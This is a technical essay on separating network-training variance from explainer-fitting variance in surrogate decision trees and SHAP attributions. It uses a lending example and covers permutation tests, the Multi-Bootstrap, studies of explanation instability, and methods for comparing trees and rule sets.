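Suppose the lender fits four trees to each of two networks, with a separate fitting seed for each tree. The null hypothesis is that both networks give the same distribution of trees. If so, the actual division of the eight trees into two groups of four was no more likely than any other.

The lender can use the statistic $B - W$ from the comparison of whole trees and shuffle the eight trees as before. If $T$ is the real value of the statistic and $R$ the number of shuffles, the p-value is

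$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with a statistic of at least } T\}}{R + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Nadaf explains that without it, a finite number of shuffles could give a p-value of exactly zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, and getting that value means only that no shuffle matched the real result.

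The smallest possible $p$ is much higher in small experiments. With four trees per network, the eight trees can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so $p$ can't be below about 0.029. With three trees per network there are only ten ways, so $p$ can't be below 0.1, and the test can't reach the 5% level however different the networks are.

If the networks share pseudo-inputs, the lender should shuffle trees only among those with the same fitting seed. For two networks, this means randomly flipping the sign of each paired difference. The three differences in the table above were all positive, but three signs have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The lender needs at least six shared sets of pseudo-inputs to get a p-value below 0.05.

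To test a claim about recipes, the lender must shuffle whole networks, keeping each network's trees together. Otherwise 15 trees for one unusual network would count as 15 pieces of evidence about the recipe. Nadaf makes the same point about a test in which 5,200 model answers came from only eight distinct questions, so the analysis used eight units. With four networks per recipe, the smallest two-sided p-value is again 0.029, however many trees the lender fits.

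Sellam and colleagues did something close to a permutation test with their pronoun systems. They had trained five systems on top of each of the 25 versions of BERT. When they grouped the systems by BERT version, the groups' average bias had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they drew groups of five at random instead, it was only 0.05, so the BERT version clearly affected the bias.

They then trained 25 more systems on each of five versions. Four of the versions were more alike than they had looked with five systems each, but the other still stood out. It differed from one of the four by 0.203, with a p-value of 0.009. That p-value is probably too small, because they seem to have picked this version for comparison after seeing that it was unusual.

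### How many trees per network?

To estimate a recipe's mean, the lender must divide its budget between networks and trees. Let $c_N$ be the cost of training a network and $c_S$ the cost of fitting a surrogate. With $k$ networks and $m$ trees for each, all with separate fitting seeds, the cost is $k(c_N + mc_S)$ and the variance of the estimated mean is $(\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_F^2/m)/k$. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to the product

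$$\Big(\sigma_N^2 + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{m}\Big)(c_N + m\,c_S).$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One is $m\,c_S\,\sigma_N^2$, which grows with $m$, and the other is $c_N\,\sigma_F^2/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_N}{c_S}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_N^2}}.$$

Suppose training a network takes 100 times as much compute as fitting a tree. The lender's variance ratio is $0.006/0.0025 = 2.4$, so $m$ is $\sqrt{240}$, or about 15. The table shows what we would get from the compute needed to fit 1,150 trees.

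| Trees per network | Networks | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 130 | 5 | 0.023 |

The lender can choose $m$ without knowing the variances precisely. Its earlier estimate, from five networks with 20 trees each, put the network variance between 0.0007 and 0.023, which gives an $m$ between about 5 and 29. If the true ratio is 2.4, choosing $m = 5$ would raise the variance of the mean by about 17%, and choosing $m = 29$ would raise it by about 5%.

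The rule applies only to estimating a recipe's mean. To compare two finished networks, the lender should use its whole budget for refits. To estimate the network variance, it needs more networks than the rule suggests. If all networks share pseudo-inputs, the lender also needs more fitting seeds, because $\sigma_C^2/m$ does not shrink as $k$ grows.

The best allocation also depends on the property. Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many training seeds a study would need to detect a 10-point gap between the two kinds of agent. For the final success rate, evaluating each agent three times instead of once reduced the number only from 11 to 9, because most of the variance was between training seeds. For the yes-or-no verdict, it reduced the number from 93 to 46. Reveron-Fonseca recommends a short pilot to estimate the variances before choosing the design.

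### Intervals that include the seeds

The lender may also want a confidence interval, such as one for the average fidelity of its recipe's trees. That average depends on which networks the lender happened to train and which applicants it tested. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for both. The lender makes a table with a row for each network and a column for each applicant. Each cell contains the share of that network's trees that agree with the network on that applicant. The lender then draws rows at random with replacement, draws columns in the same way, and averages the resulting table. The spread of this average over 1,000 repetitions measures its uncertainty.

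When each seed has several runs, Sellam and colleagues average over all of them in every repetition, so each entry covers all of a network's trees. To compare two treatments of the same networks, they use the same random rows for both. They did this to compare each BERT version before and after further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The ranges of the bias correlation before and after overlapped, but pairing each version with its own original showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

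Resampling only the seeds or only the test items can make a result look more certain than it is. In another comparison, Sellam and colleagues tested whether using the swapped text from the start of training reduced the bias further. The difference was 0.064. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both the seeds and the 60 occupations in the test, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds.

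The method works best with many seeds. With five networks, resampling understates the variance between networks by a fifth on average, because it measures variation around the mean of those five rather than the recipe's true mean.

Some studies add the seeds by formula instead. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), which tests detectors of fake videos, trains each detector with three seeds and uses

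$$SE^2 = V_{\text{boot}} + \frac{s^2}{3},$$

where $V_{\text{boot}}$ is the bootstrap variance from the choice of participants and $s^2$ is the variance between seeds. Because three seeds give such a rough value of $s^2$, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2.

Including multiple seeds in the calculation can change the conclusion. In one comparison in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 5.1 times the half-width of the bootstrap interval. The interval initially excluded zero, but it contained zero once the calculation included the five seeds.

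A lender that can train only one network for some of its loan products can estimate the seed variance from the others. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools it across 16 configurations of a small language model, 15 with two seeds each and one with five. This gives 19 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation between runs of 0.0036 in the units of the loss. The study's earlier estimate, inferred from the spread of the effects with one seed per configuration, was almost three times as large. Nadaf similarly adds a pooled seed variance to the intervals for models trained with a single seed.

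Pooling makes the estimate much more stable. The three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With 19 degrees of freedom, the interval for the same standard deviation would run from about 3.3 to 6.4. But pooling assumes that every configuration varies equally between seeds. If the lender's networks for mortgages vary much more between seeds than its networks for car loans, a pooled value will make the mortgage intervals too narrow.

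### A protocol

1. Write down the claim, the property of the tree that will test it, and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Fix the data split and the generator. Use separate seeds for training, pseudo-inputs and the fitting algorithm, and save every network.
3. Fit trees to two copies of one network, first with the same fitting seed and then with different ones.
4. Plant changes of several sizes in that network and find the smallest one that the analysis detects.
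5. Run a pilot with a few networks and a few shared fitting seeds, estimate the variances, and choose the number of networks and trees.
6. Train the networks for the main experiment. Pair every network with every fitting seed to compare networks, or use separate fitting seeds to estimate a recipe's mean.
7. Shuffle trees to test a claim about particular networks, and whole networks to test a claim about recipes. Report the size of the difference with an interval that covers every source of variation in the claim.

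## What have studies that varied the network and the explainer found?

Researchers have run parts of such a protocol on feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. These studies are only indirect evidence about the lender's surrogate trees. But like a surrogate tree, an attribution can change when the network changes or when the explanation method makes new random choices.

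### SHAP with separate seeds

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, takes the gap between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that gap among the inputs. To work out each input's share, it replaces different combinations of inputs with values from a "background" sample of other cases. If the lender's network gives an applicant a 60% risk of default and the average is 20%, SHAP might attribute 25 points of the gap to debt and 15 to income.

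Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used separate seeds to train the model and draw the background sample. They tested five kinds of model, two of them neural networks, on four tabular datasets. German Credit and Diabetes have fewer than 1,000 cases each, while ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (predicting serious late payment) each have around 45,000. They varied one seed over five values while holding the other fixed, and compared all ten pairs of explanations for each test case.

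Model seeds generally caused more disagreement than explainer seeds on the two small datasets, with exceptions for some models, while explainer seeds caused more on the two large ones. The table shows how much disagreement the explainer seed alone could cause for one network, a transformer for tabular data, with 100 background cases per run.

| Dataset | Two runs name different leading inputs | Five runs don't all name the same one |
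|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

For about two thirds of the people in Give Me Some Credit, then, at least one of five runs would have given a different main reason, although the network and its prediction stayed the same. This can happen even when the prediction is confident. The transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but one run listed the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, and another listed savings, checking account and credit history. That applicant was unusual. For the typical German Credit applicant, three inputs each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

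The scores themselves changed very little. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of explanations with a benchmark based on randomly generated scores, and almost none of the distances exceeded it. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the set of top three inputs changed in 49% of the same comparisons. A small error can reorder inputs that have similar scores, just as it can change which split is chosen when two are nearly tied.

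Dataset size could plausibly matter for two reasons. A small dataset probably leaves more room for retrained models to differ. It also makes the explainer look more stable, because backgrounds drawn from a small training set overlap more. Two backgrounds of 100 drawn from the 313 training cases in Diabetes share about 32 cases on average, while two drawn from the 36,000 in Give Me Some Credit share almost none. But there are only four datasets, and they also differ in subject and in how rare the bad outcome is, so we can't be sure size is the cause.

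Hwang and colleagues point out that their experiment was not fully crossed, because they did not run every combination of seeds. With the explainer seed fixed, the interaction between model and explainer inflates the model's side of the comparison, as it did when the lender used a single fitting seed. With the lender's numbers, the two results would be 0.0055 and 0.006, almost a tie, although the fitting variance is 2.4 times the network variance. The finding for the large datasets is still fairly safe, because the explainer's side was larger despite this inflation, but the finding for the small datasets is less secure.

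The explainer seed also did not control the sampling that SHAP may use to choose which combinations of inputs to try. This sampling should matter little for datasets with at most ten inputs, where the budget covered every combination, so the 42.9% probably comes almost entirely from the background. German Credit has 16 inputs, and SHAP could try 1,024 of their 65,536 combinations. Even when the background was the full training set, the top three inputs changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons between runs on the same neural network.

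### Other explanation methods

The relative effects of the two seeds may differ for other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual, for example, describes a change to the inputs that would change the prediction, such as "you would have been approved with 2,000 less debt". It depends on how far the applicant's score is from the approval threshold, as well as on how much each input matters.

Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.50, and in both networks each 1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 0.01. If network 1 gives an applicant 0.48 and network 2 gives the same applicant 0.46, the counterfactual is 2,000 less debt for network 1 and 4,000 less for network 2. The recommended reduction doubles even though debt has the same effect on the score in both networks.

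Black (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, found that this kind of counterfactual advice often fails when a deep network is retrained from different initial weights or with a single training example left out. Asking for a larger change, so that the applicant ends up further past the threshold, did not reliably solve the problem. The network's confidence at the new point and how smoothly its output varied around that point mattered more.

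The balance also depends on how much sampling the explainer does, because SHAP's sampling error shrinks with more background cases. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the transformer's top three changed fell from 49% to 19%. With enough background cases, model seeds might have mattered more on this dataset too.

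Explanations also vary with the choice of explanation method, which neither seed controls. Swamy (2025), in the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared five methods on models of students in online courses and found that they disagreed systematically about the same students and models. If the lender switched methods when it retrained, its explanations could change for that reason alone.

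### Studies that changed only the network

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) trained 100 models on each of three credit and insurance datasets, changing only the seed. They calculated SHAP-style attributions for 1,000 people. The table gives the chance that two models have different sets of top inputs for the same person. Two sets count as the same only if they contain the same inputs and each input pushes the risk in the same direction.

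| Dataset | Top three differ | Top five differ | A top-five input reverses direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 60.9% | 0.6% |

The last column is the most worrying for a lender. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, about one person in ten could learn that an input counted against them and then, after a routine retraining, that it counted in their favour.

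Brunet and colleagues controlled explainer noise by using the same random samples and the same 100 background cases for every model. Two models that gave the same output everywhere would then get identical explanations, so any difference must come from the models. But this holds the noise fixed rather than removing it, and another set of 100 cases could give somewhat different rates. The background does matter, since replacing the 100 cases with a single average applicant raised the first figure for UCI Credit Card from 51.1% to 72.1%.

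Hwang and colleagues also used the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so we can compare the two results. New models with the same background changed the top three features in 35.6% of comparisons. New backgrounds with the same transformer changed them in 49%, even though the second count ignored changes of direction. The models and data preparation differed, so this comparison doesn't properly estimate the two variances, but it suggests that explainer noise can be as large as the effect of retraining.

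Uncertain predictions do not reliably indicate unstable explanations. Brunet and colleagues compared how much the models' risk predictions for each person differed with how much their explanations differed. The two were almost uncorrelated on two of the datasets and weakly to moderately correlated on Give Me Some Credit. An attribution depends on how the output changes as the inputs change, which can differ between models that give the same output for a person. Brunet and colleagues also showed that when two inputs to a linear model are correlated, as income and debt might be, the weights on those inputs can vary more among nearly optimal models.

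Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, varying the seed, the data order and dropout. To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If it is right with frequency $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|,$$

which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. SHAP explanations of the X-ray networks had a consistency of 33%, so the classifier was right about 83% of the time. For a support vector machine, a model whose training involves much less randomness, the figure was 94%.

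Those two numbers come from different datasets, since the support vector machine classified digits. Comparing results on the digits alone is fairer, and the contrast is even more striking, because no single network there scored above 7%. But this measure shows whether explanations can be told apart, not how much they differ. A small shift that appears in nearly every image could let the classifier identify the network almost perfectly, while a doctor looking at the explanations might notice nothing.

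Watson and colleagues did not measure explainer noise directly by rerunning SHAP with new random choices on a fixed network. When they compared a network with itself, the difference was exactly zero, which shows only that the explanation is repeatable if nothing changes. They argue that the networks must be responsible for the inconsistency because the explanations scored well on standard quality measures and these scores were only weakly related to consistency. That doesn't follow, because an explanation can track a model well on average and still vary between runs, as the unstable approximation trees did.

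Two other results are better evidence about the cause of the inconsistency. Consistency was also low with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's gradients along a path between two inputs and doesn't need random samples. The support vector machine, however, did not look inconsistent. If SHAP noise had been the main cause, it should have affected that model too, unless SHAP was much more stable for that kind of model. The networks probably caused most of the inconsistency, but the size of SHAP's contribution is unknown.

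### Do the explanations form clusters?

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, tested whether the explanations of retrained networks vary around one typical explanation or fall into distinct groups. For Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, Bensmail trained 200 networks on each of five splits of the data, averaged each network's SHAP scores over cases near the decision threshold, and clustered the results. Every split produced two clusters, although the networks' accuracy was about 85% throughout. The reported entropies imply that the smaller cluster contained roughly 34% to 41% of the networks. Capital gains had a strongly negative average score in one cluster and a weakly negative one in the other. On a breast cancer dataset, all the networks fell into one cluster.

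The evidence does not establish that the clusters are separate groups. Bensmail judged them by their silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other and is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. The scores were between 0.41 and 0.57. Points spread evenly along a line, with no gap, would score about 0.63 when cut in half. In another experiment, Bensmail varied the regularisation of a logistic regression, and the explanations moved along a continuous path, but the method still reported two clusters. The Adult Income networks may lie along a similar continuum. Cutting a continuum in two could also explain why the clusters had similar centres in most of the splits.

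Bensmail rules out explainer noise, arguing that SHAP is deterministic for a fixed model. The results of Hwang and colleagues show that this holds only when the background is fixed and any sampling of combinations is either repeatable or unnecessary. Bensmail used the same background for every network, but reports no repeated SHAP runs on one network, and Adult Income has about 100 inputs after preparation, far too many to try every combination. Independent noise is an unlikely explanation for the pattern because it would normally blur two clusters together instead of creating them, but a few repeated runs would have settled the question.

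Bensmail also describes the clusters as distinct predictive mechanisms, but acknowledges that they need not be true causal mechanisms. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) is more cautious, stating that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

### Averaging over an ensemble

One remedy for explanations that change with retraining is to train several networks and explain their average output. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this on five financial datasets in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. They trained 1,000 networks on each dataset, changing only the initial weights, and grouped them into separate ensembles of up to 20. They then measured how often two ensembles gave the same top five inputs, with the same directions, for a given person. With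 input gradients, which involve no sampling, the median probability of agreement on the Give Me Some Credit dataset rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. They also tested SHAP-based explanations, using the same cases throughout, and report that the values had converged, so explainer noise should have had little effect.

Training 20 networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley and colleagues looked for ways to enlarge an ensemble with less. One was to add small random changes to a trained network's weights and average the results. Another was to take extra networks from points on a curved path between two trained networks, because such a path can often avoid the rise in loss found along the straight line between them. On a dataset of home-equity loans, ordinary ensembles needed 12 trained networks to reach about 40% agreement, while the two methods combined needed two.

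For SHAP with a fixed background, the gain in consistency follows from simple arithmetic. If $\bar f$ is the average of $k$ networks, then the score of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j(x; \bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_j(x; f_i).$$

The variance between independent ensembles of $k$ networks is therefore $1/k$ of the variance between single networks. With four networks per ensemble, the standard deviation halves, although the individual networks still differ from each other as much as before.

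Averaging also changes what is being explained. Suppose income scores +0.10 in half of the lender's networks and −0.10 in the other half. A large ensemble would reliably give income a score near zero, which describes the ensemble correctly but none of the networks in it. Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation". This explanation is appropriate if the lender makes its decisions with the ensemble, but if the lender still uses network 1, it may give applicants reasons that don't apply to their decisions.

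An ensemble doesn't always improve consistency much, at least by a strict measure. Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 34% for ensembles of three X-ray networks, almost the same as for single networks.

Reducing explainer noise can also change what is being estimated. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a small set of cluster centres, which made SHAP much more repeatable. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs then differed from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. A larger random background is a safer way to reduce the noise because it brings the explanation closer to the full-data result.

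### From attributions to trees and rules

None of these experiments fitted a tree or a rule list. Bensmail mentions rule-based summaries as a possible extension, and Hwang and colleagues leave methods other than SHAP to future work. The tree experiments described earlier don't separate the two sources of variance, because the tests of approximation trees kept one forest fixed and consistency scores compare trees after both seeds have changed. The lender would have to run a crossed design on its own networks to learn how much of the variance in its trees comes from each source.

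The SHAP results are a poor guide to that division, because removing fitting noise from the top of a tree takes far fewer queries to the network. With ten inputs and 100 background cases, explaining one applicant with SHAP takes up to 102,400 queries. The lender could use the same number to label a pseudo-sample for a whole tree. If splitting on income beats splitting on debt by 0.002, as in the earlier example, a pseudo-sample of that size would practically never put debt at the root. So for the first split, network seeds could easily matter more than fitting seeds, even on a large dataset where the opposite was true for SHAP.

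The tree loses this advantage further down. After four even splits, only 6,400 generated applicants would reach each node, and an equally close choice between splits would come out wrong in about 5% of refits. A wrong split there also changes every split below it.

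## Does a different tree mean that the network computes a different function?

Suppose the lender draws so many pseudo-samples that refitting never changes a tree, yet the root still switches from income to debt when the lender retrains the network. The two networks must differ, but the difference may be tiny, because a small change in a network can produce a completely different tree.

### A near-tie between two networks

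Suppose that splitting on income reduces the Gini index by 0.121 for network A, while splitting on debt reduces it by 0.119. For network B, the two figures are swapped. Every tree fitted to A then starts with income and every tree fitted to B starts with debt, however often the lender refits them. The table shows how similar the networks can be. For simplicity, the trees can test only whether income is high and whether debt is low, though the networks also use other inputs.

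| Group | Applicants | Approved by A | Approved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| High income, high debt | 250 | 123 | 122 |
| Low income, low debt | 250 | 122 | 123 |
| Low income, high debt | 250 | 5 | 5 |

Network A approves 373 of the 500 applicants with high incomes (74.6%) and 372 of the 500 with low debt (74.4%). When a network approves half of all applicants and a split puts half on each side, the split reduces the Gini index by $2(p-0.5)^2$, where $p$ is the approval rate on one side. The reduction is therefore 0.121 for the income split and 0.119 for the debt split.

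Network B could differ from A by refusing one applicant whom A approves and approving one whom A refuses, a disagreement rate of 0.2%. The same counts would fit a rate of 1% if most of the changes within each group cancelled out. Retrained networks often disagree more than this, so such near-ties should be common.

Refitting has no effect here, so the variance calculation would attribute the switch entirely to the networks. That attribution is correct, but the calculation measures how much the tree changes from one network to another, and the tree can change a lot even when the networks differ only slightly.

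With only one split, A's tree approves everyone with a high income and B's tree approves everyone with low debt. The trees disagree about 500 of the 1,000 applicants, although the networks may disagree about only two. If the lender allows a second level of splits, the trees still have different roots but agree about everybody, because both approve only applicants with high income and low debt.

### Comparing trees by their answers

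In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes process engineers who lost confidence in decision trees because new batches of data from the same factory produced radically different trees. Turney objects to comparing trees by their form, since two logically equivalent trees can look very different. The paper instead measures how often two trees give the same answer. With 10,000 random inputs, the standard error of this rate is at most half a percentage point.

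*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) calls the two approaches semantic and structural. For trees, the lender can also check whether two are exactly equivalent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that inspecting the leaves is enough to do this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the trees. The trees compute the same function if no leaf of one overlaps with a leaf of the other that gives a different answer.

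Agreement also depends on which inputs the lender uses. Suppose 98% of real applicants have either high income and low debt or low income and high debt. The one-split trees then agree on 98% of real applicants, but on only half of generated applicants whose income and debt are independent. Turney prefers a uniform distribution over all possible inputs because it removes such correlations. As with the disagreement rate between networks, the lender should measure agreement on real applicants to learn how many decisions differ, and on independent inputs to learn whether the rules differ.

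A low disagreement rate between two networks on real applicants also doesn't establish that they would respond alike to a change in an applicant's debt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when one language model can help to explain another, compares both the models' outputs and how those outputs change when parts of the input are removed.

### How much fidelity can change

The disagreement rate limits how much worse a tree can perform on the other network. Let $F_A(T)$ be the fidelity of tree $T$ to network A, $F_B(T)$ its fidelity to network B, and $d$ the disagreement rate. Where the networks agree, $T$ matches both or neither. Only the remaining share $d$ of inputs can affect one fidelity differently from the other, so for any tree

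$$|F_A(T) - F_B(T)| \le d.$$

Now let $T_A$ be the tree with the highest possible fidelity to A, and $T_B$ the one with the highest possible fidelity to B. Then

$$F_B(T_A) \;\ge\; F_A(T_A) - d \;\ge\; F_A(T_B) - d \;\ge\; F_B(T_B) - 2d.$$

The first and last steps use the inequality above. The middle step holds because no tree matches A better than $T_A$. So if the networks disagree on 1% of applicants and the lender tests both trees on B, the best tree for A is at most 2 percentage points worse than the best tree for B, even if the two trees look completely different.

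In *Learning from Multiple Sources*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) prove a more general result for models that learn from several related data sources. For yes-or-no classification, the error on the target source is at most the best achievable error, plus twice the average disagreement with the sources used, plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. They warn that the bound can be loose.

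The factor of 2 does not carry over directly if the trees imitate scores and the lender measures squared error. The upper bound from the general theorem is then four times the best error plus six times the average squared difference between the networks. The lender can avoid these larger factors by taking the square root of each average squared error, because root-mean-square errors obey the ordinary triangle inequality. The root-mean-square error on B of the best tree for A then exceeds that of the best tree for B by at most twice the root-mean-square difference between the networks.

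The $2d$ bound requires the same input distribution throughout and the same size limit for both trees. It also requires each tree to be the best one for its network, which the usual algorithms don't guarantee. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) describes these algorithms as greedy because they pick the best split at each node without considering later splits. Lu and Lee use a greedy search for their distillation trees and acknowledge that it may miss the best tree overall, a problem that more pseudo-samples don't solve.

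A greedy tree can violate the bound by a wide margin. Suppose both networks approve large loans to high earners and small loans to low earners, and refuse nearly everyone else. Income and loan size together explain almost every decision, but neither is useful alone, because the approval rate is about half on both sides of either split. Network A makes a few exceptions for applicants from one region, which gives region a slight advantage at the root, so its tree splits on region first. Network B makes its few exceptions for high earners who want small loans, so its tree starts with income or loan size.

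If the trees are limited to two levels, B's tree can imitate B almost perfectly, while A's tree splits on region first and does little better than guessing. The networks might disagree on 1% of applicants, yet A's tree would be nearly 50 percentage points less accurate than B's when tested on B. The first inequality still holds, because A's tree imitates both networks about equally badly.

If A's tree is $g$ points below the best possible fidelity to A, the bound becomes $2d + g$. The lender can look for a large $g$ by trying a less greedy algorithm. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) considers the best $k$ splits at each node instead of only the best one. This made trees significantly more accurate, and with $k = 8$ they sometimes matched an algorithm that searches for optimal trees. Most of the extra search may be needed near the root. *Near Optimal Decision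 Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) found near-optimal trees on every dataset where greedy splits did less harm near the leaves. Both papers studied trees fitted to ordinary data, so the gains in fidelity to a network could differ.

### The cross-fidelity table

The lender can put all four fidelities in a two-by-two table. For the one-split trees in the near-tie example, with two disagreements in 1,000 applicants, it looks like this:

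| | Tested on network A | Tested on network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to A | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| Tree fitted to B | 74.4% | 74.6% |

Each row shows one tree tested on both networks. By the first inequality, the gap within a row can't exceed the disagreement rate, so the networks must disagree at least as often as the larger of the two gaps. Each column shows two trees tested on the same network, and the gap within it is the fidelity the lender would lose by using the wrong tree. That loss is only 0.2 points here, so the switch at the root hardly matters for fidelity.

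Other results call for different conclusions.

| Result | A's tree on A, on B | B's tree on A, on B | Least possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees nearly interchangeable | 90%, 89% | 89%, 90% | 1% |
| Each tree better on its own network | 90%, 84% | 84%, 90% | 6% |
| A's tree worse on both networks | 80%, 80% | 89%, 90% | 1% |
| Both trees worse on network B | 90%, 76% | 89%, 77% | 14% |

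In the second case, the trees have captured a real difference between the functions. In the third, A's tree is probably a poor fit, perhaps because of a bad greedy choice at the root, and the lender should fit it again before comparing anything. In the last case, the networks disagree on at least 14% of inputs even though the trees perform almost equally well on either network, so neither tree describes what changed.

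The networks can differ substantially even when the gaps are small. If a tree matches A on half of the disagreements and B on the other half, its row has no gap. The networks' disagreement rate is at most the sum of the tree's error rates against each of them. In the first case, A's tree has error rates of 10% and 11%, so the networks could disagree up to 21% of the time. Even if both networks produce the same tree, with 90% fidelity to each, they could still disagree up to 20% of the time. The lender should measure $d$ directly and report it beside the table.

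The comparison should also test the trees on new inputs, because a tree can fit accidental details of its own pseudo-sample, which would make it look better on its own network. Several refits for each network would show how large the gaps are compared with ordinary fitting variance.

### Grounded rule sets

A cross-fidelity table shows how large a difference is but not which applicants it affects. The lender could try to identify them by comparing two independent trees, but near-ties would produce many irrelevant changes. Nair and colleagues avoid some of these with a method they call grounding, in which the second surrogate keeps the rules of the first unless there is a good enough reason to drop them.

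Their surrogates are sets of rules such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 10,000", and the surrogate approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule. To fit a grounded set to the new model, they minimise

$$\sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z}\sum_{k \in K_i} w_k + c_u n \sum_{k \in U}(1 - w_k).$$

Here $P$ contains the applicants the model approves and $Z$ those it refuses. The variable $\xi_i$ is 1 if no selected rule covers approved applicant $i$, so the first sum counts wrong refusals. The variable $w_k$ is 1 if the set includes rule $k$, and $K_i$ contains the rules that applicant $i$ satisfies, so the second sum counts wrong approvals, once for each selected rule the applicant satisfies. In the last term, which is new, $U$ contains the old rules, $n$ is the number of applicants, and dropping an old rule adds as much to the total as $c_u n$ errors. A separate constraint limits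 the total length of the rules.

With 10,000 applicants and $c_u = 0.01$, the penalty for dropping a rule equals 100 errors. In the near-tie example, a debt rule would make only 20 fewer errors than the old income rule, so the grounded set keeps the income rule. With $c_u = 0.001$, the penalty equals 10 errors, and the debt rule would replace the income rule.

Nair and colleagues tested whether grounding hides real changes by deliberately introducing changes to a model. They fitted a rule set to the model, picked one of its rules, and changed the training labels of cases that satisfied only that rule, each with a probability between 50% and 100%. They then retrained the model, fitted new rule sets with and without grounding, and checked whether the comparison identified the chosen rule as changed. They did this on seven datasets with three kinds of model and four values of $c_u$ from 0.0001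 to 0.1.

With a small enough penalty, the method recovered nearly all of the strongest changes. At $c_u = 0.1$ it often failed, because old rules survived even when the data no longer supported them. For example, if a rule covers 8% of applicants and the new model refuses all of them, keeping the rule adds $0.08n$ errors, while dropping it adds a penalty of $0.1n$, so the rule stays unless dropping it makes room for a much better one. Small penalties still made the rule sets more similar than they were without grounding, so the lender can start with a low penalty and test the method on its own planted changes before raising it.

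Comparing the rule sets can also mislead. Nair and colleagues match each old rule with the most similar new one, either by the cases they cover or by the wording of their conditions. An income rule and a debt rule can cover almost the same people despite their different wording. "Over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree" are worded similarly but have no people in common. Coverage is therefore the better measure for questions about the network's function.

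In one example, the rule sets for a random forest and a boosted ensemble had a coverage similarity of only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nair and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ. But some of the difference may come from the forest's poor surrogate, because its rule set had a fidelity of 81%, compared with 94% for the boosted ensemble's.

### Joint surrogate trees

In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues fit one tree to both models at once. The two surrogates share their first splits and separate only further down, so the lender can see where their decisions begin to differ.

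At each node, the algorithm can look for the split that leaves the lowest total impurity when it adds the impurities for the two models. It can also find the best split for each model separately. If these leave impurities $I_A$ and $I_B$, and the best shared split leaves a total of $I_{AB}$, the surrogates separate when

$$I_A + I_B \le \alpha\, I_{AB}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the two surrogates separate at once, because separate splits are never worse than a shared one. Lower values of $\alpha$ favour sharing. For the lender's near-tie, separate splits leave $0.379 + 0.379 = 0.758$ and a shared split leaves $0.379 + 0.381 = 0.760$, so the surrogates share the root for any $\alpha$ below about 0.997. Income and debt tie exactly as the shared split, so the root could still vary between refits, but it would always be the same for both networks.

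In their experiments, Haldar and colleagues used a simpler condition that favours sharing even more. The surrogates separate only when the best split for at least one of the models would leave no impurity. Below that point, each model gets its own branches. Where a leaf for one model overlaps with a leaf for the other and the two give different answers, the method reports a rule describing the overlap.

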